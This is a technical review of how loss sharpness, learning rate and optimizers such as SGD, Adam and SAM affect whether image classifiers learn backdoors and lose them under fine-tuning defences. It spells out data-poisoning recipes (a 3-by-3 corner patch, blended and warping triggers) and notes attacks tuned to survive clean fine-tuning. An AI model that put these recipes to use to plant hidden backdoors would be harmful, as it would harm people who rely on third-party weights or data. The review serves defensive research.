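# How Loss-Landscape Sharpness, Learning Rate and Optimizer Choice Affect Whether Neural Networks Learn and Lose Backdoors

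## How backdoors are learned and removed, and what sharpness means

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned rule that produces an output the attacker chose whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. On other inputs, the network behaves normally. Attackers usually plant the rule by adding altered examples to the training data, though someone who controls the training run or the finished weights can write it in more directly. The threat is practical because most people who use neural networks download weights, rent someone else's computers or collect data they cannot inspect. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1 per cent of participants used third-party weights.

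A network learns a backdoor, and sometimes loses it, through optimization, which adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape whose coordinates are the weights, with training as a walk downhill into a valley. Sharpness is the steepness of the valley's walls, the learning rate controls the length of each step, and the optimizer is the rule that chooses the next step. All three affect both acquisition, when the network learns the trigger, and removal, when a defender tries to erase the trigger without damaging the network, and the same setting can help in one phase and hurt in the other.

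### Planting a trigger in CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, dogs and ships, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who alters 10 per cent of the training images, a share called the poisoning rate. The attacker adds a white square of 3 by 3 pixels to the lower right corner of each of these images and changes its label to class 0, airplane. The victim then trains an ordinary image classifier on the full training set, including the altered images.

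The network learns about the square only from its training data. The 5,000 poisoned images show dogs, trucks, frogs and other things, but they all have a white square in the corner and the label "airplane". A network that still classifies a patched dog as a dog has a high loss on a tenth of its training data. The easiest way to reduce that loss is to detect the square and let it override everything else in the picture.

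Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images that it classifies as the attacker's chosen class. Here, that is the share of the 9,000 non-airplane test images that the network classifies as "airplane" after the square is stamped on them. Airplane images are excluded because classifying them correctly would count as a successful attack. The backdoored network of Zhu and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 91.82 per cent and an ASR of 93.79 per cent, so it classifies about 8,440 of the 9,000 stamped images as airplanes.

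A victim cannot detect a backdoor from clean accuracy, as Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets*, which introduced the attack. On handwritten digits with one bright pixel as the trigger, their backdoored networks had an error rate on clean images at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and failed to output the attacker's label on at most 0.09 per cent of triggered images. In a traffic-sign detector, they found groups of units in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. Below, "trigger neurons" are units whose activation changes strongly with the trigger.

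Later attacks mostly change what the trigger looks like. The corner-patch attack is still called BadNets. The Blended attack, introduced in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), mixes a whole picture k faintly into the image x, giving αk + (1 − α)x. The usual k is a Hello Kitty cartoon, and Zhu and colleagues set α to 0.1. Using a random-noise pattern as k, Chen and colleagues reached an ASR above 97 per cent with only 115 poisoned samples in a face-recognition system whose dataset held around 600,000 images.

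*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight, smooth, fixed warp of the image as its trigger, rather than an added pattern. Networks trained in the ordinary way on such images tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the warping, so Nguyen and Tran also train on images with a randomly disturbed warp and the correct label, which forces the network to recognize the specific trigger warp. The attacker must therefore control the training run as well as the data. Low-frequency triggers, labelled "LF" in most tables, come from *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021). They found that existing triggers leave abrupt pixel-to-pixel changes that natural photographs rarely have, and that a detector trained to look for these caught 98.5 per cent of triggered images, so they optimized a trigger to vary smoothly across the image.

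### What the defender does

In most of this literature, the defender has the trained network and clean data equal to a few per cent of the training set, but has never seen the trigger. The simplest defence is plain fine-tuning, which means training all the weights further on the clean images with the ordinary loss and optimizer. In the running example, Zhu and colleagues use 5 per cent of the training set (2,500 images), a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 256 and 100 passes through the data, or roughly a thousand weight updates. Most other settings follow BackdoorBench, a shared code base and benchmark that many papers on backdoors use. Its current version covers 20 attacks and 32 defences (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *BackdoorBench*).

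The same recipe gives very different results from one trigger to the next:

| Attack | Clean accuracy before and after (%) | ASR before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.82 → 90.29 | 93.79 → 1.70 |
| WaNet | 92.80 → 93.14 | 98.90 → 1.26 |
| Blended | 93.44 → 92.48 | 97.71 → 82.22 |
| LF | 93.01 → 92.37 | 99.06 → 93.89 |

Across the ten attacks that Zhu and colleagues tested, average ASR fell from 95.71 to 38.81 per cent. Results varied widely by attack, with the rate dropping almost to zero for some and barely changing for others.

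It is surprising that plain fine-tuning ever removes a backdoor. No clean image contains the trigger, so the loss that the defender minimizes (the clean loss) does not measure the backdoor. The defender would like to raise the triggered loss, which is the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label, but cannot compute it. Fine-tuning can therefore remove the backdoor only as a side effect, when updates that reduce the clean loss also disturb the weights that the trigger uses. These updates may be small because the network already classifies clean images well. Zhu and colleagues give this as the reason fine-tuning failed against the Blended attack, where the weights in the last convolutional layer had barely changed after 100 passes. How far the weights move, and in which directions, depends on the optimizer.

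### The optimizers

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient g of the loss on that batch (the list of slopes, one per weight) and steps against it:

w ← w − ηg

Here w stands for all the weights and η is the learning rate. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running sum of past ones:

u ← βu + g, then w ← w − ηu

With the common momentum setting β = 0.9, a gradient that keeps pointing the same way builds up to ten times its size. A learning rate of 0.01 with momentum can therefore move weights about as fast as 0.1 without it, so two papers that report the same learning rate may move weights at different speeds if only one uses momentum.

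Adam, from Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gives every weight its own scale. It keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the gradient's square, corrects both for having started at zero, and divides:

w ← w − η · m / √v

A tiny constant in Adam's denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 10 and another a steady gradient of 0.01. SGD moves the first a thousand times as far as the second, whereas Adam moves both by about η. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant factor doesn't change Adam's steps, because the factor cancels. When a network already fits its data and its gradients are tiny, SGD takes tiny steps, but Adam can still take steps of nearly full size if the gradients agree from batch to batch. If they mostly flip sign, m shrinks and so does the step.

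Annealing means lowering the learning rate η towards zero during training. Nguyen and Tran start at 0.01 and divide by ten every 100 passes through the training data. Another common schedule follows the falling half of a cosine curve. Both schedules make late updates much smaller than early ones, so a fine-tuning run that starts at training's final rate also starts with very small updates.

### Curvature in one weight and in many

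The loss L(w) = ½aw² has a single weight, w, and its minimum is at w = 0. Its slope at w is aw, and its second derivative is a everywhere, so a is the sharpness of the minimum. Moving a distance d from the minimum raises the loss by ½ad². A move of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by 0.1 when a = 20, but by only 0.005 when a = 1.

A network has millions of weights, so the second derivatives of its loss form a matrix called the Hessian. The entry for weights i and j is the rate at which the slope along i changes as j changes. Curvature can differ between directions in weight space, and the largest curvature in any direction is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, λmax. At a minimum, a small move of length d raises the loss by at most about ½λmax·d², and a move along λmax's eigenvector raises it by about that much. For example, the two-weight loss ½(20x² + y²) has a curvature of 20 along x and 1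 along y, so λmax is 20.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, use "sharpness" only for λmax, the largest eigenvalue of the training loss's Hessian, and *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) does the same. Others use the word for related quantities, such as the Hessian's trace, the sum of all its eigenvalues. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that λmax is related to how well a network generalizes. On a quadratic, gradient descent with learning rate η diverges once λmax exceeds 2/η, so λmax limits how large the learning rate can be.

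The Hessian depends on the loss as well as the weights. The victim's training loss covers both clean and poisoned images, but the defender can evaluate only the loss on clean images. The same weights may be sharp for one of these losses and flat for the other, so we need to specify the loss when we call a network sharp.

### An optimizer that looks for flat ground

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) tries to steer training towards flat minima. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, define sharpness without the Hessian, as the largest rise in loss that any move of length ρ or less can cause. Near a minimum, and for small ρ, that is about ½λmax·ρ², so the two definitions largely agree there. Their optimizer minimizes the worst loss within that radius. Finding the true worst point would be expensive, so each update makes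 do with a guess. The inner step climbs a distance ρ straight up the gradient:

e = ρg / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The outer step computes a new gradient at w + e, goes back to w and descends with it:

w ← w − η · (gradient at w + e)

That takes two gradient computations per update in place of one. (The method of Zhu and colleagues uses an adaptive variant that lets large weights move further in the inner step.)

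We can see the detour's effect by computing one step in the sharp valley (a = 20) and one in the flat valley (a = 1), starting each where the slope is 1, with η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1.

| | Sharp valley, a = 20 | Flat valley, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.05 | 1 |
| Slope there | 1 | 1 |
| Step under SGD | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Weight after the climb | 0.15 | 1.1 |
| Slope after the climb | 3 | 1.1 |
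| Step under SAM | 0.03 | 0.011 |

SGD uses only the slope at the current weights, so it treats the two valleys alike. SAM measures the slope a little further uphill, where the wall of the sharp valley is steeper, so its update to the sharp weight is nearly three times as large. In general, an uphill step of length ρ adds aρ to the slope, where a is the curvature.

The bias is stronger when both directions belong to one network, because SAM's climb then goes mostly along the steeper direction. On ½(20x² + y²) at x = y = 0.5, the slope is 10 in x and 0.5 in y, so nearly all of the climb is along x. SAM's step is 20 per cent longer than SGD's in x, but only 1 per cent longer in y.

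A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so SAM can't make the valley flatter. It ends up oscillating around the bottom, by about 0.011 to either side in the sharp valley and 0.0005 in the flat one. In a real network, however, curvature varies from place to place, and a push that never dies down in narrow valleys can move the weights into wider ones.

### The argument for flattening

Several backdoor defences rest on some version of the theory that backdoored networks sit in sharp minima and that the sharpness lies in the trigger neurons. On this theory, an optimizer that flattens the minimum erases the trigger.

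The claim about sharp minima is a conjecture in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) and an observation with a supporting theorem in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024). Both papers explain that a backdoored network has a larger λmax and a larger trace than a benign network because it has to fit two different data distributions, clean and poisoned. Whether this holds is an empirical question, and λmax also depends on factors unrelated to poisoning, such as the learning rate.

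The evidence for where the sharpness is located is less direct. Zhu and colleagues rank neurons by trigger-activated change (TAC), the average difference that the trigger makes to a neuron's activation, and find that high-ranking neurons tend to have large weights. They fine-tune with SAM to perturb those neurons most. But the size of a weight is not the curvature of the loss along it, and a link between the two would have to be shown separately.

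*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* reports that when fine-tuning removes the backdoor, the network also moves to a smoother minimum. Both changes happen in the same training run, so the smoothness might cause the removal or only accompany it.

A defender who has only clean data may also be unable to remove a backdoor by flattening the loss. Suppose a trigger neuron outputs zero on every clean image, which is close to what Gu and colleagues described in their traffic-sign detector. Changing the weights leading out of that neuron then has no effect on the clean loss. Both slope and curvature along those weights are zero, so SAM on clean data does not update them, whatever they do when the trigger appears. Flattening can erase the trigger only if the trigger neurons respond at least a little to ordinary images, or if the backdoor rule shares weights with features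 that do.

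## Whether backdoored networks sit in sharper minima

The argument for flattening relies on the claim that poisoning leaves a network in a sharper minimum than clean training would. Some papers measure sharpness on the clean loss, others on the triggered loss, and others on the loss over the mixed training set that the victim minimized. Evidence that the triggered loss is sharper does not show that the clean loss is sharper too.

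### Sharp for which loss

Because Hessians average in the same way as losses, the Hessian of the training loss at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent is 0.9 times the clean Hessian plus 0.1 times the triggered Hessian. Suppose the clean loss has a λmax of 20, the triggered loss has a λmax of 1,000, and each loss is flat in the direction where the other is sharpest. The training loss then has a curvature of 18 along the clean loss's sharpest direction and 100 along the triggered loss's. Its λmax is 100, five times that of the clean loss, even though the backdoor has not made the clean loss any sharper.

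A defender with only clean images can measure the 20 but not the 100 or the 1,000. The removal argument therefore holds only if the clean loss is sharper in a backdoored network than in a benign one and the trigger depends on the directions in which the clean loss is sharp.

A sharp triggered loss would also help the defender because a small disturbance of the weights could then break the backdoor. Attackers can counter this by making the triggered loss flatter. *BadCLIP++* (2026) tries to do so in CLIP-type models, which learn to match images with captions, so that the backdoor survives clean fine-tuning. Its triggered loss had a λmax of 1.60 × 10⁵, against 3.27 × 10⁵ for an earlier attack called BadCLIP and 4.23 × 10⁵ for a variant of it. Halving λmax lets the weights move about 1.4 times as far in the worst direction for the same rise in loss. All three models carry a backdoor, so the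 sharpness of the triggered loss depends heavily on how the attacker trains.

### A thirtyfold gap between benign and backdoored networks

The main evidence that backdoored networks have a sharper clean loss comes from two papers with largely the same authors. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* measures λmax on CIFAR-10 for PreActResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. λmax is 20.1 for a benign network and between 564 and 716 for backdoored ones, or 28 to 36 times as high.

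The table shows λmax, with the percentage ASR in brackets, before and after fine-tuning for 100 passes over about 1 per cent of the training set. The Trojan attack uses a trigger designed to activate chosen neurons, and the Dynamic attack generates a different trigger for each image. Natural-gradient fine-tuning, a defence, uses an estimate of curvature to adjust each update.

| Attack | Backdoored | All layers, SGD | Last layer only, SGD | Last layer only, natural gradient |
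|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 573.8 (100) | 4.42 (4.87) | 556.1 (98.27) | 2.79 (1.86) |
| Blended | 715.5 (100) | 4.65 (4.77) | 541.7 (97.29) | 2.43 (0.38) |
| Trojan | 616.3 (100) | 3.41 (3.78) | 613.0 (96.25) | 2.74 (2.64) |
| Dynamic | 564.2 (100) | 2.34 (4.73) | 446.5 (93.58) | 1.19 (1.17) |

Sharpness and ASR rise and fall together in every row. Where SGD on the last layer failed to remove the backdoor, λmax stayed in the hundreds. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* adds four attacks, and λmax ranges from 514.1 to 717.6 across its eight backdoored networks.

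The purified networks are also about seven times flatter than the benign one, so fine-tuning did more than undo an effect of poisoning. A benign network might flatten just as much under the same fine-tuning, in which case the low values in the table would mostly be an effect of fine-tuning on a small clean dataset, and we could learn very little about backdoors from them. The flatter networks were not better classifiers. For example, fine-tuning all layers of the BadNets network cut its clean accuracy from 92.96 to 85.92 per cent.

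The second paper is not an independent replication. Its starting values for BadNets, Blended, Trojan and Dynamic are identical to those in the natural-gradient paper. Its λmax, trace and ASR after Fisher-information purification also exactly match the earlier paper's values after natural-gradient fine-tuning, although the two methods differ. For adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), a defence that removes neurons sensitive to small weight changes, all sixteen entries for these attacks have the same digits after the decimal point as the earlier paper's entries for fine-tuning all layers. These overlaps suggest that some entries came from a reused or mistyped table rather than new measurements. Other researchers need to re-measure the values after removal.

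It is also unclear which loss these numbers were computed from. The natural-gradient paper says the Hessian was computed on the clean training set. The appendix of the Fisher-information paper describes a loss over clean images plus triggered images with their true labels, and says that each Hessian came from a single batch of 200 images. A backdoored network puts triggered images in the attacker's class, so its loss on them under the true labels is large and far from a minimum. If the appendix describes the actual computation, much of the 573.8 could come from triggered images that no defender has.

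### Does a second distribution force a worse minimum?

Both papers attribute the gap to the need to fit clean and poisoned data at once. The Fisher-information paper supports this with a theorem about Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the gradient can change as the weights move. The theorem uses one constant, L_c, for clean images and another, L_b, for triggered images with their true labels.

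In the proof, L_b is larger because a small group of weights carries the trigger. A slight change to those weights can make the network ignore the trigger and recognize the object again, so the gradient on triggered images changes abruptly while the gradient on clean images hardly changes. Since λmax cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant, the paper concludes that the backdoored network is sharper.

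That conclusion does not follow, because a higher upper bound on λmax does not imply a higher λmax. The larger constant also applies to triggered images. For clean images, the proof gives backdoored and benign networks the same bound, L_c. The removal argument depends on the backdoored network having a sharper clean loss, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one.

The natural-gradient paper also argues that the loss surface must be rough somewhere, because a small change to the input flips the output. But this is roughness with respect to the input, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, measured roughness with respect to both inputs and weights in logistic regression on handwritten digits. Poisoning raised the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian only marginally, and that of the input Hessian much more.

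The reason is easiest to see in linear regression, where the weight Hessian is XᵀX and X is the matrix of input images. This Hessian does not depend on the labels, so relabelling a tenth of the images as "airplane" leaves it unchanged. Stamping a patch δx on a fraction α of the images moves a class average by at most about α|δx|. If α = 0.1 and the patch, as a vector, is a tenth as long as the class average, the average lengthens by at most 1 per cent and the matching eigenvalue grows by at most about 2 per cent. Granziol and Flynn say that their theory does not extend to deep networks, but it shows that a model can learn a second distribution without its weight landscape becoming much sharper. Any extra sharpness in a backdoored deep network would therefore need an explanation specific to deep networks.

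### BackdoorBench finds mostly flat clean landscapes

Wu and colleagues measured clean and triggered sharpness separately for PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at a 10 per cent poisoning rate, using 1,024 randomly chosen images. Most of their backdoored networks sat at relatively flat points of the clean loss. They singled out WaNet, the image-warping attack, as very sharp, with a clean λmax of 176.2, but that is only about a third of the lowest value in the Fisher-information paper for the same architecture, dataset and poisoning rate.

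The triggered loss varied more from attack to attack. LF, Trojan and SIG (which overlays a faint wave pattern) use the same trigger on every image. Their triggered loss was even flatter than the clean loss, so a backdoor does not require a sharp triggered loss. For WaNet, the Dynamic attack and SSBA, whose triggers vary with the image, the triggered loss could be very sharp. It was also very sharp for BadNets, even though its white square never changes. Wu and colleagues suggest that the square produces a path of unusually strong activations through the network.

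The two groups also disagree about how defences affect sharpness. Wu and colleagues tested four defences against BadNets and Blended and report that the landscapes generally became sharper, especially after ANP and after anti-backdoor learning, which isolates suspicious training examples and then unlearns them. Two defences based on fine-tuning left the clean landscape flat. The Fisher-information paper reports the opposite for ANP, with λmax falling from several hundred to between 8 and 12. ANP performed relatively well in BackdoorBench's own tests. If it removes backdoors while making the clean loss sharper, removal does not require flattening.

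Wu and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the Hessian of the triggered loss after a defence, because the network is no longer at a minimum of that loss. A two-class example shows how misleading this Hessian can be. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the attacker's label on a triggered image. The usual classification loss is −log p. Its slope with respect to the score that determines p is −(1 − p), and its curvature is p(1 − p).

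| | Probability of attacker's label | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor intact | 0.999 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| Backdoor half removed | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Backdoor gone | 0.001 | −0.999 | 0.001 |

The curvature is the same whether the backdoor works perfectly or is gone. Only the slope distinguishes the two cases, and λmax does not measure slope.

### One function, any sharpness

λmax belongs to a particular set of weights, and many sets of weights compute the same function. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by a, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by b. Doubling a and halving b changes no output. If the network has to return 1 for an input of 1, its loss is ½(ab − 1)², and at any minimum with ab = 1 the largest eigenvalue is a² + b².

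λmax is 2 when a = b = 1, and 100.01 when a = 10 and b = 0.1. The two networks give the same output on every input, triggered or clean, so they have the same clean accuracy and ASR. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) extends this to deep networks, proving that there is an equivalent set of weights at which the Hessian of the loss has arbitrarily large eigenvalues, usually in many directions at once.

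The trace has a similar problem. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) shows that uniformly rescaling the weight coordinates multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor, so the trace can be set to any value. The relative sizes of the eigenvalues stay the same, and the paper bases its own sharpness measure on them.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) answers the objection by pointing out that anyone who rescales the weights must also rescale the regularization, the penalty that training puts on large weights, or else the model has changed. In the tiny network, a penalty on a² + b² would favour a = b = 1 over the lopsided version. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) adds that rescaling also alters gradients, yet people still use gradient descent. But it also argues that shrinking the weights through regularization should raise Hessian-based sharpness, so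 it does not defend λmax.

Rescaling is probably a minor worry when comparing two networks trained with the same recipe, because the recipe tends to determine the scale of the weights. It matters more when one network has been pruned, or fine-tuned with a different recipe. λmax also can't be used to test downloaded weights for backdoors, because an attacker can rescale the layers before publishing them.

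### Schedule, fit and cause

The training schedule can change λmax without any poison. Plain gradient descent has a stability limit of 2/η, which is 200 at a learning rate of 0.01. The Fisher-information paper starts at that rate and divides it by ten every 100 passes through the data. By the end of its 250 passes, the rate is 0.0001 and the limit is 20,000. (Momentum and small batches change these figures, but the limit still rises as the learning rate falls.) Two networks that stop at different learning rates have therefore trained under very different limits. The paper also mentions training backdoored networks for longer to secure a high ASR. If its benign network had a shorter run, the thirtyfold gap combines the effects of poison and training time.

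BackdoorBench's WaNet result has a related weakness because WaNet changes the training run as well as the data, whereas BadNets, Blended and LF change only the data. WaNet's clean λmax of 176.2 could therefore reflect the different training, the warping trigger or both. Wu and colleagues take the value as a sign that a backdoor can affect how a network learns clean samples.

Sharpness also depends on how well a network fits its clean images. The curvature p(1 − p) is about 0.01 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and 0.09 when it gives 0.9, so a modest drop in confidence can make the clean loss several times sharper. Poisoning can cause such a drop. For one attack that leaves labels unchanged, Wu and colleagues found that the backdoored network classified 99 per cent of the defender's clean images correctly at a 5 per cent poisoning rate, but only 92 per cent at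 10 per cent. The poison would then cause the sharpness, but any other data that is hard to fit might do the same, and flattening the loss on those clean images would not necessarily change how the network responds to the trigger.

Adding more attacks to the comparison does not solve this. The eight attacks in the Fisher-information paper differ in trigger, clean accuracy and poisoning rate (80 per cent for two of them), and all are compared with a single reported benign λmax of 20.1. A better experiment would train benign and backdoored networks from the same starting weights on the same schedule, repeat this over several seeds, and compare them at equal clean loss. It would also train networks on randomly mislabelled images with no trigger, to separate the effect of a backdoor from that of data that is hard to fit.

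Changing sharpness directly is more informative than comparing attacks. In the Fisher-information paper, adding a flatness penalty to BadNets training lowered the attack success rate from 100 to 76.04 per cent at the strongest setting. Flatness made the trigger harder to learn, but the network still assigned most triggered images to the attacker's class.

Granziol and Flynn's logistic regression comes closer to controlling for schedule. Its loss has only one minimum, so the schedule can affect how close training gets to that minimum but not which minimum it approaches. The small rise in weight curvature there is therefore hard to attribute to the learning rate, but it is also far too small to support the general claim that a second distribution produces a sharp minimum. Granziol and Flynn also cite handcrafted backdoors, which Hong, Carlini and Kurakin wrote directly into the weights in 2022,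 with Hessian eigenvalues up to 100 times smaller.

### A backdoor in the flat directions of the clean loss

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, expect hidden backdoors to lie mostly along directions in which the clean loss is flat. Moving weights along a sharp direction damages clean predictions, so ordinary testing would expose a backdoor that required such a change.

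They checked this on a network small enough to compute the full Hessian, an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. They trained it on clean handwritten digits, then continued training with a Blended attack that used random noise as the trigger. Over five seeds, the finished networks had a clean accuracy of 93.5 per cent and an ASR of 97.6 per cent. The weight change in the second stage, which installed the backdoor, lay mainly in flat directions of the clean loss.

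The results for gradients were similar. When the Hessian's directions were ordered from sharpest to flattest, the first 208 accounted for 90 per cent of the squared length of gradients from clean images. Reaching the same share for triggered images took the first 1,605 directions.

The experiment used one small network and a Hessian computed from 50 images of a single digit, and the backdoor was added after clean training. A network that learns both tasks from the start may store the trigger differently. The result also leaves some room for the flattening argument. A random gradient would need about 11,250 of the 12,500 directions to reach 90 per cent, while the trigger's gradients need only 1,605, so they still strongly favour the sharper directions. They are much less concentrated in sharp directions than the gradients of ordinary images, but they are not confined to directions that clean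 data leaves untouched.

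## Trigger neurons and their link to sharpness

The argument for flattening also depends on the sharp directions of the clean loss involving the weights that the trigger uses. Most of the evidence on this concerns individual neurons. In a convolutional network, "neuron" usually means a channel, which is one filter applied across the whole image.

### Four ways to pick out a trigger neuron

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced trigger-activated change (TAC) as a measure of how strongly a neuron reacts to the trigger. For neuron k it is

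TAC_k = average over clean images x of ‖h_k(x) − h_k(x′)‖

where h_k(x) is the neuron's output on x, and x′ is the same image with the trigger added. A channel's output is a small map of numbers, so the bars stand for the length of the difference between two maps. A neuron that the trigger switches off scores as highly as one that it switches on.

Only someone who knows the trigger can compute TAC. Defenders therefore rank neurons by other properties and hope that the rankings agree:

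| Property | What it measures | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| High TAC | Change in the neuron's output when the trigger appears | The trigger |
| Large weight norm | Overall size of the neuron's weights | The weights only |
| High sensitivity | Rise in clean loss when the neuron's weights are scaled up or down | Clean images |
| Large gradient norm | Slope of the clean loss along the neuron's weights | Clean images |

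Sensitivity is the closest of these to curvature because it measures a rise in loss, but it also depends on weight size. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) multiplies each neuron's weights by a factor between 0.6 and 1.4, and its bias by another, choosing the factors that most raise the loss on clean data. Suppose two neurons both have a curvature of 2 along their weights, but one has a weight norm of 1 and the other a norm of 3. Scaling by 1.4 moves the first neuron's weights by 0.4 and the second's by 1.2, so the loss rises by 0.16 and 1.44. The second neuron appears nine times as sensitive, although the curvature is the same for both.

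### Weight norms and gradients

Zheng and colleagues expected trigger neurons to have large weights because a small patch has to produce a big change inside the network, and a neuron's weights limit how much its output can change for a given change in the input. In a ResNet-18 image classifier with a BadNets backdoor, this limit correlated strongly with TAC. Zhu and colleagues tested ten attacks on PreActResNet18 and found that weight norm also rose with TAC among the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer. They suggest that large weights let the trigger's features override the normal ones.

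They then looked at why plain fine-tuning had barely changed these weights in the Blended network. On the first batch, the gradients were small for all the neurons and no larger for those with high TAC than for the rest, so plain fine-tuning did not tend to change the trigger neurons more than the others.

These gradients cannot show where the clean loss is sharp. The gradient is zero at a minimum, however sharp the minimum is, and this network already fitted its clean images well.

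Weight norm is also an unreliable guide to curvature. Many image classifiers use batch normalization, which rescales each channel's output to a learned mean and spread. If it directly follows a convolution, doubling a channel's weights doesn't change the network's output. A step of fixed length then changes the weights by half as much relative to their size, so the curvature along them falls to a quarter, and larger weights go with a flatter loss. Normalization can also cancel out perturbations to the weights. Wu and Wang avoid this by scaling the normalization layer's own parameters.

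### What unlearning reveals

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, measured gradients while changing a network's weights to raise its loss on clean images, which moves it away from its minimum. They call this clean unlearning. Over one pass through the data, neurons in the last convolutional layer had larger gradient norms in backdoored networks than in a clean network.

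This does not contradict the results of Zhu and colleagues, who compared neurons within one backdoored network. It also does not show that the larger gradients belong to trigger neurons in particular. A sharper clean loss would produce larger gradients away from the minimum, but so would larger activations, because a weight's gradient is proportional to its input activation. Lin and colleagues favour the activation explanation. The highest average activation they recorded was 1.71 in the backdoored network and 0.57 in the clean one.

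Their second experiment is more informative about individual neurons. They continued clean unlearning until clean accuracy fell to about 10 per cent, then added up how far each neuron's weights had moved. They did the same with triggered images, raising the triggered loss until the ASR fell to a similar level. In all four attacks shown, the neurons whose weights moved most in one run also tended to be those whose weights moved most in the other. When they took TAC as the correct ranking, weight change in clean unlearning identified more of the top neurons than clean activation, the Lipschitz limit of Zheng and colleagues or the ANP ranking did.

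This is the best support for the idea that the sharpness is in the trigger neurons, because moving uphill from a minimum changes the weights faster along sharp directions. In the two valleys with curvatures of 20 and 1, a climb that starts 0.001 from the bottom with a learning rate of 0.01 is, after 20 steps, 0.038 from the bottom of the sharp valley and 0.0012 from the bottom of the flat one. If a neuron's weights move far in clean unlearning, the clean loss may therefore be sharp along them.

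However, unlearning that destroys the classifier moves the weights far beyond the region where this calculation holds. Lin and colleagues found that clean unlearning mostly increased the neurons' activations on triggered images and only slightly changed those on clean images. They think the increase suppresses the neurons' contribution to clean predictions. If so, the neurons' weights could change a lot because changing them damages clean predictions, even if the loss near the original minimum is fairly flat along those weights.

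### When large weights make the clean loss sharp

A two-layer network shows how curvature depends on both the size of a neuron's weights and its response to clean images. One hidden neuron receives v, the strength of the trigger pattern in an image. It multiplies v by a weight a, replaces a negative result with zero (ReLU), and multiplies what remains by a second weight b. When av is positive, the neuron adds abv to the network's output.

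Let the loss be half the squared error, and let the rest of the network supply whatever else the correct output needs, so that the error is zero. The output changes at a rate of bv as a changes, and at a rate of av as b changes. The largest curvature along these two weights is then

(a² + b²)v²

The table compares a neuron with small weights to one whose weights are three times as large.

| Strength of trigger pattern | Curvature, a = b = 1 | Curvature, a = b = 3 |
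|---|---|---|
| 1, trigger present | 2 | 18 |
| 0.1, faint resemblance in a clean image | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0, no resemblance | 0 | 0 |

The trigger neuron's large weights multiply its curvature by nine wherever it responds. But an ordinary neuron with a = b = 1 that responds fully to a clean image contributes a curvature of 2, and the trigger neuron contributes more than that only on clean images where v exceeds one third. If only one clean image in ten resembles the trigger at all, averaging over the data also divides the trigger neuron's contribution by ten.

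The correlation between weight norm and TAC does not show that trigger neurons make the clean loss sharp, because a neuron that adds 18 to the curvature of the triggered loss may add nothing to the curvature of the clean loss.

### Neurons that are silent on clean images

The last row of the table is the hard case for flattening, because SAM on clean data leaves a silent neuron's weights alone.

Larger perturbations can sometimes activate such a neuron without the trigger. Suppose its weighted sum on clean images is 1.0 and its bias is −1.2. The total is −0.2, so the ReLU outputs zero. Multiplying the weights by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6 gives 1.4 − 0.72 = 0.68, so the neuron now fires on clean images. With an outgoing weight of 3, it adds about 2 to the output.

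ANP can find this perturbation because its search starts from random factors. In this example, about three in ten random starts activate the neuron, which gives the search a gradient to follow. SAM starts its search from the current weights, where the gradient for this neuron is zero. It could activate the neuron only by changing earlier layers enough to alter the neuron's input.

Wu and Wang's experiments suggest that clean data can often activate the backdoor in this way. As the allowed perturbations grew, backdoored networks misclassified more clean images than a benign network did, mostly as the attacker's class. The benign network's errors went mainly to an unrelated class.

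Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the neurons least active on clean images carry the backdoor. They pruned (disabled) these neurons without fine-tuning the networks afterwards. Clean accuracy fell from 91.82 to 82.52 per cent for BadNets and from 93.44 to 81.25 per cent for Blended, but the ASR was still 97.22 and 99.31 per cent, respectively. The backdoor in these networks did not depend on the least active neurons, which makes the hard case less likely.

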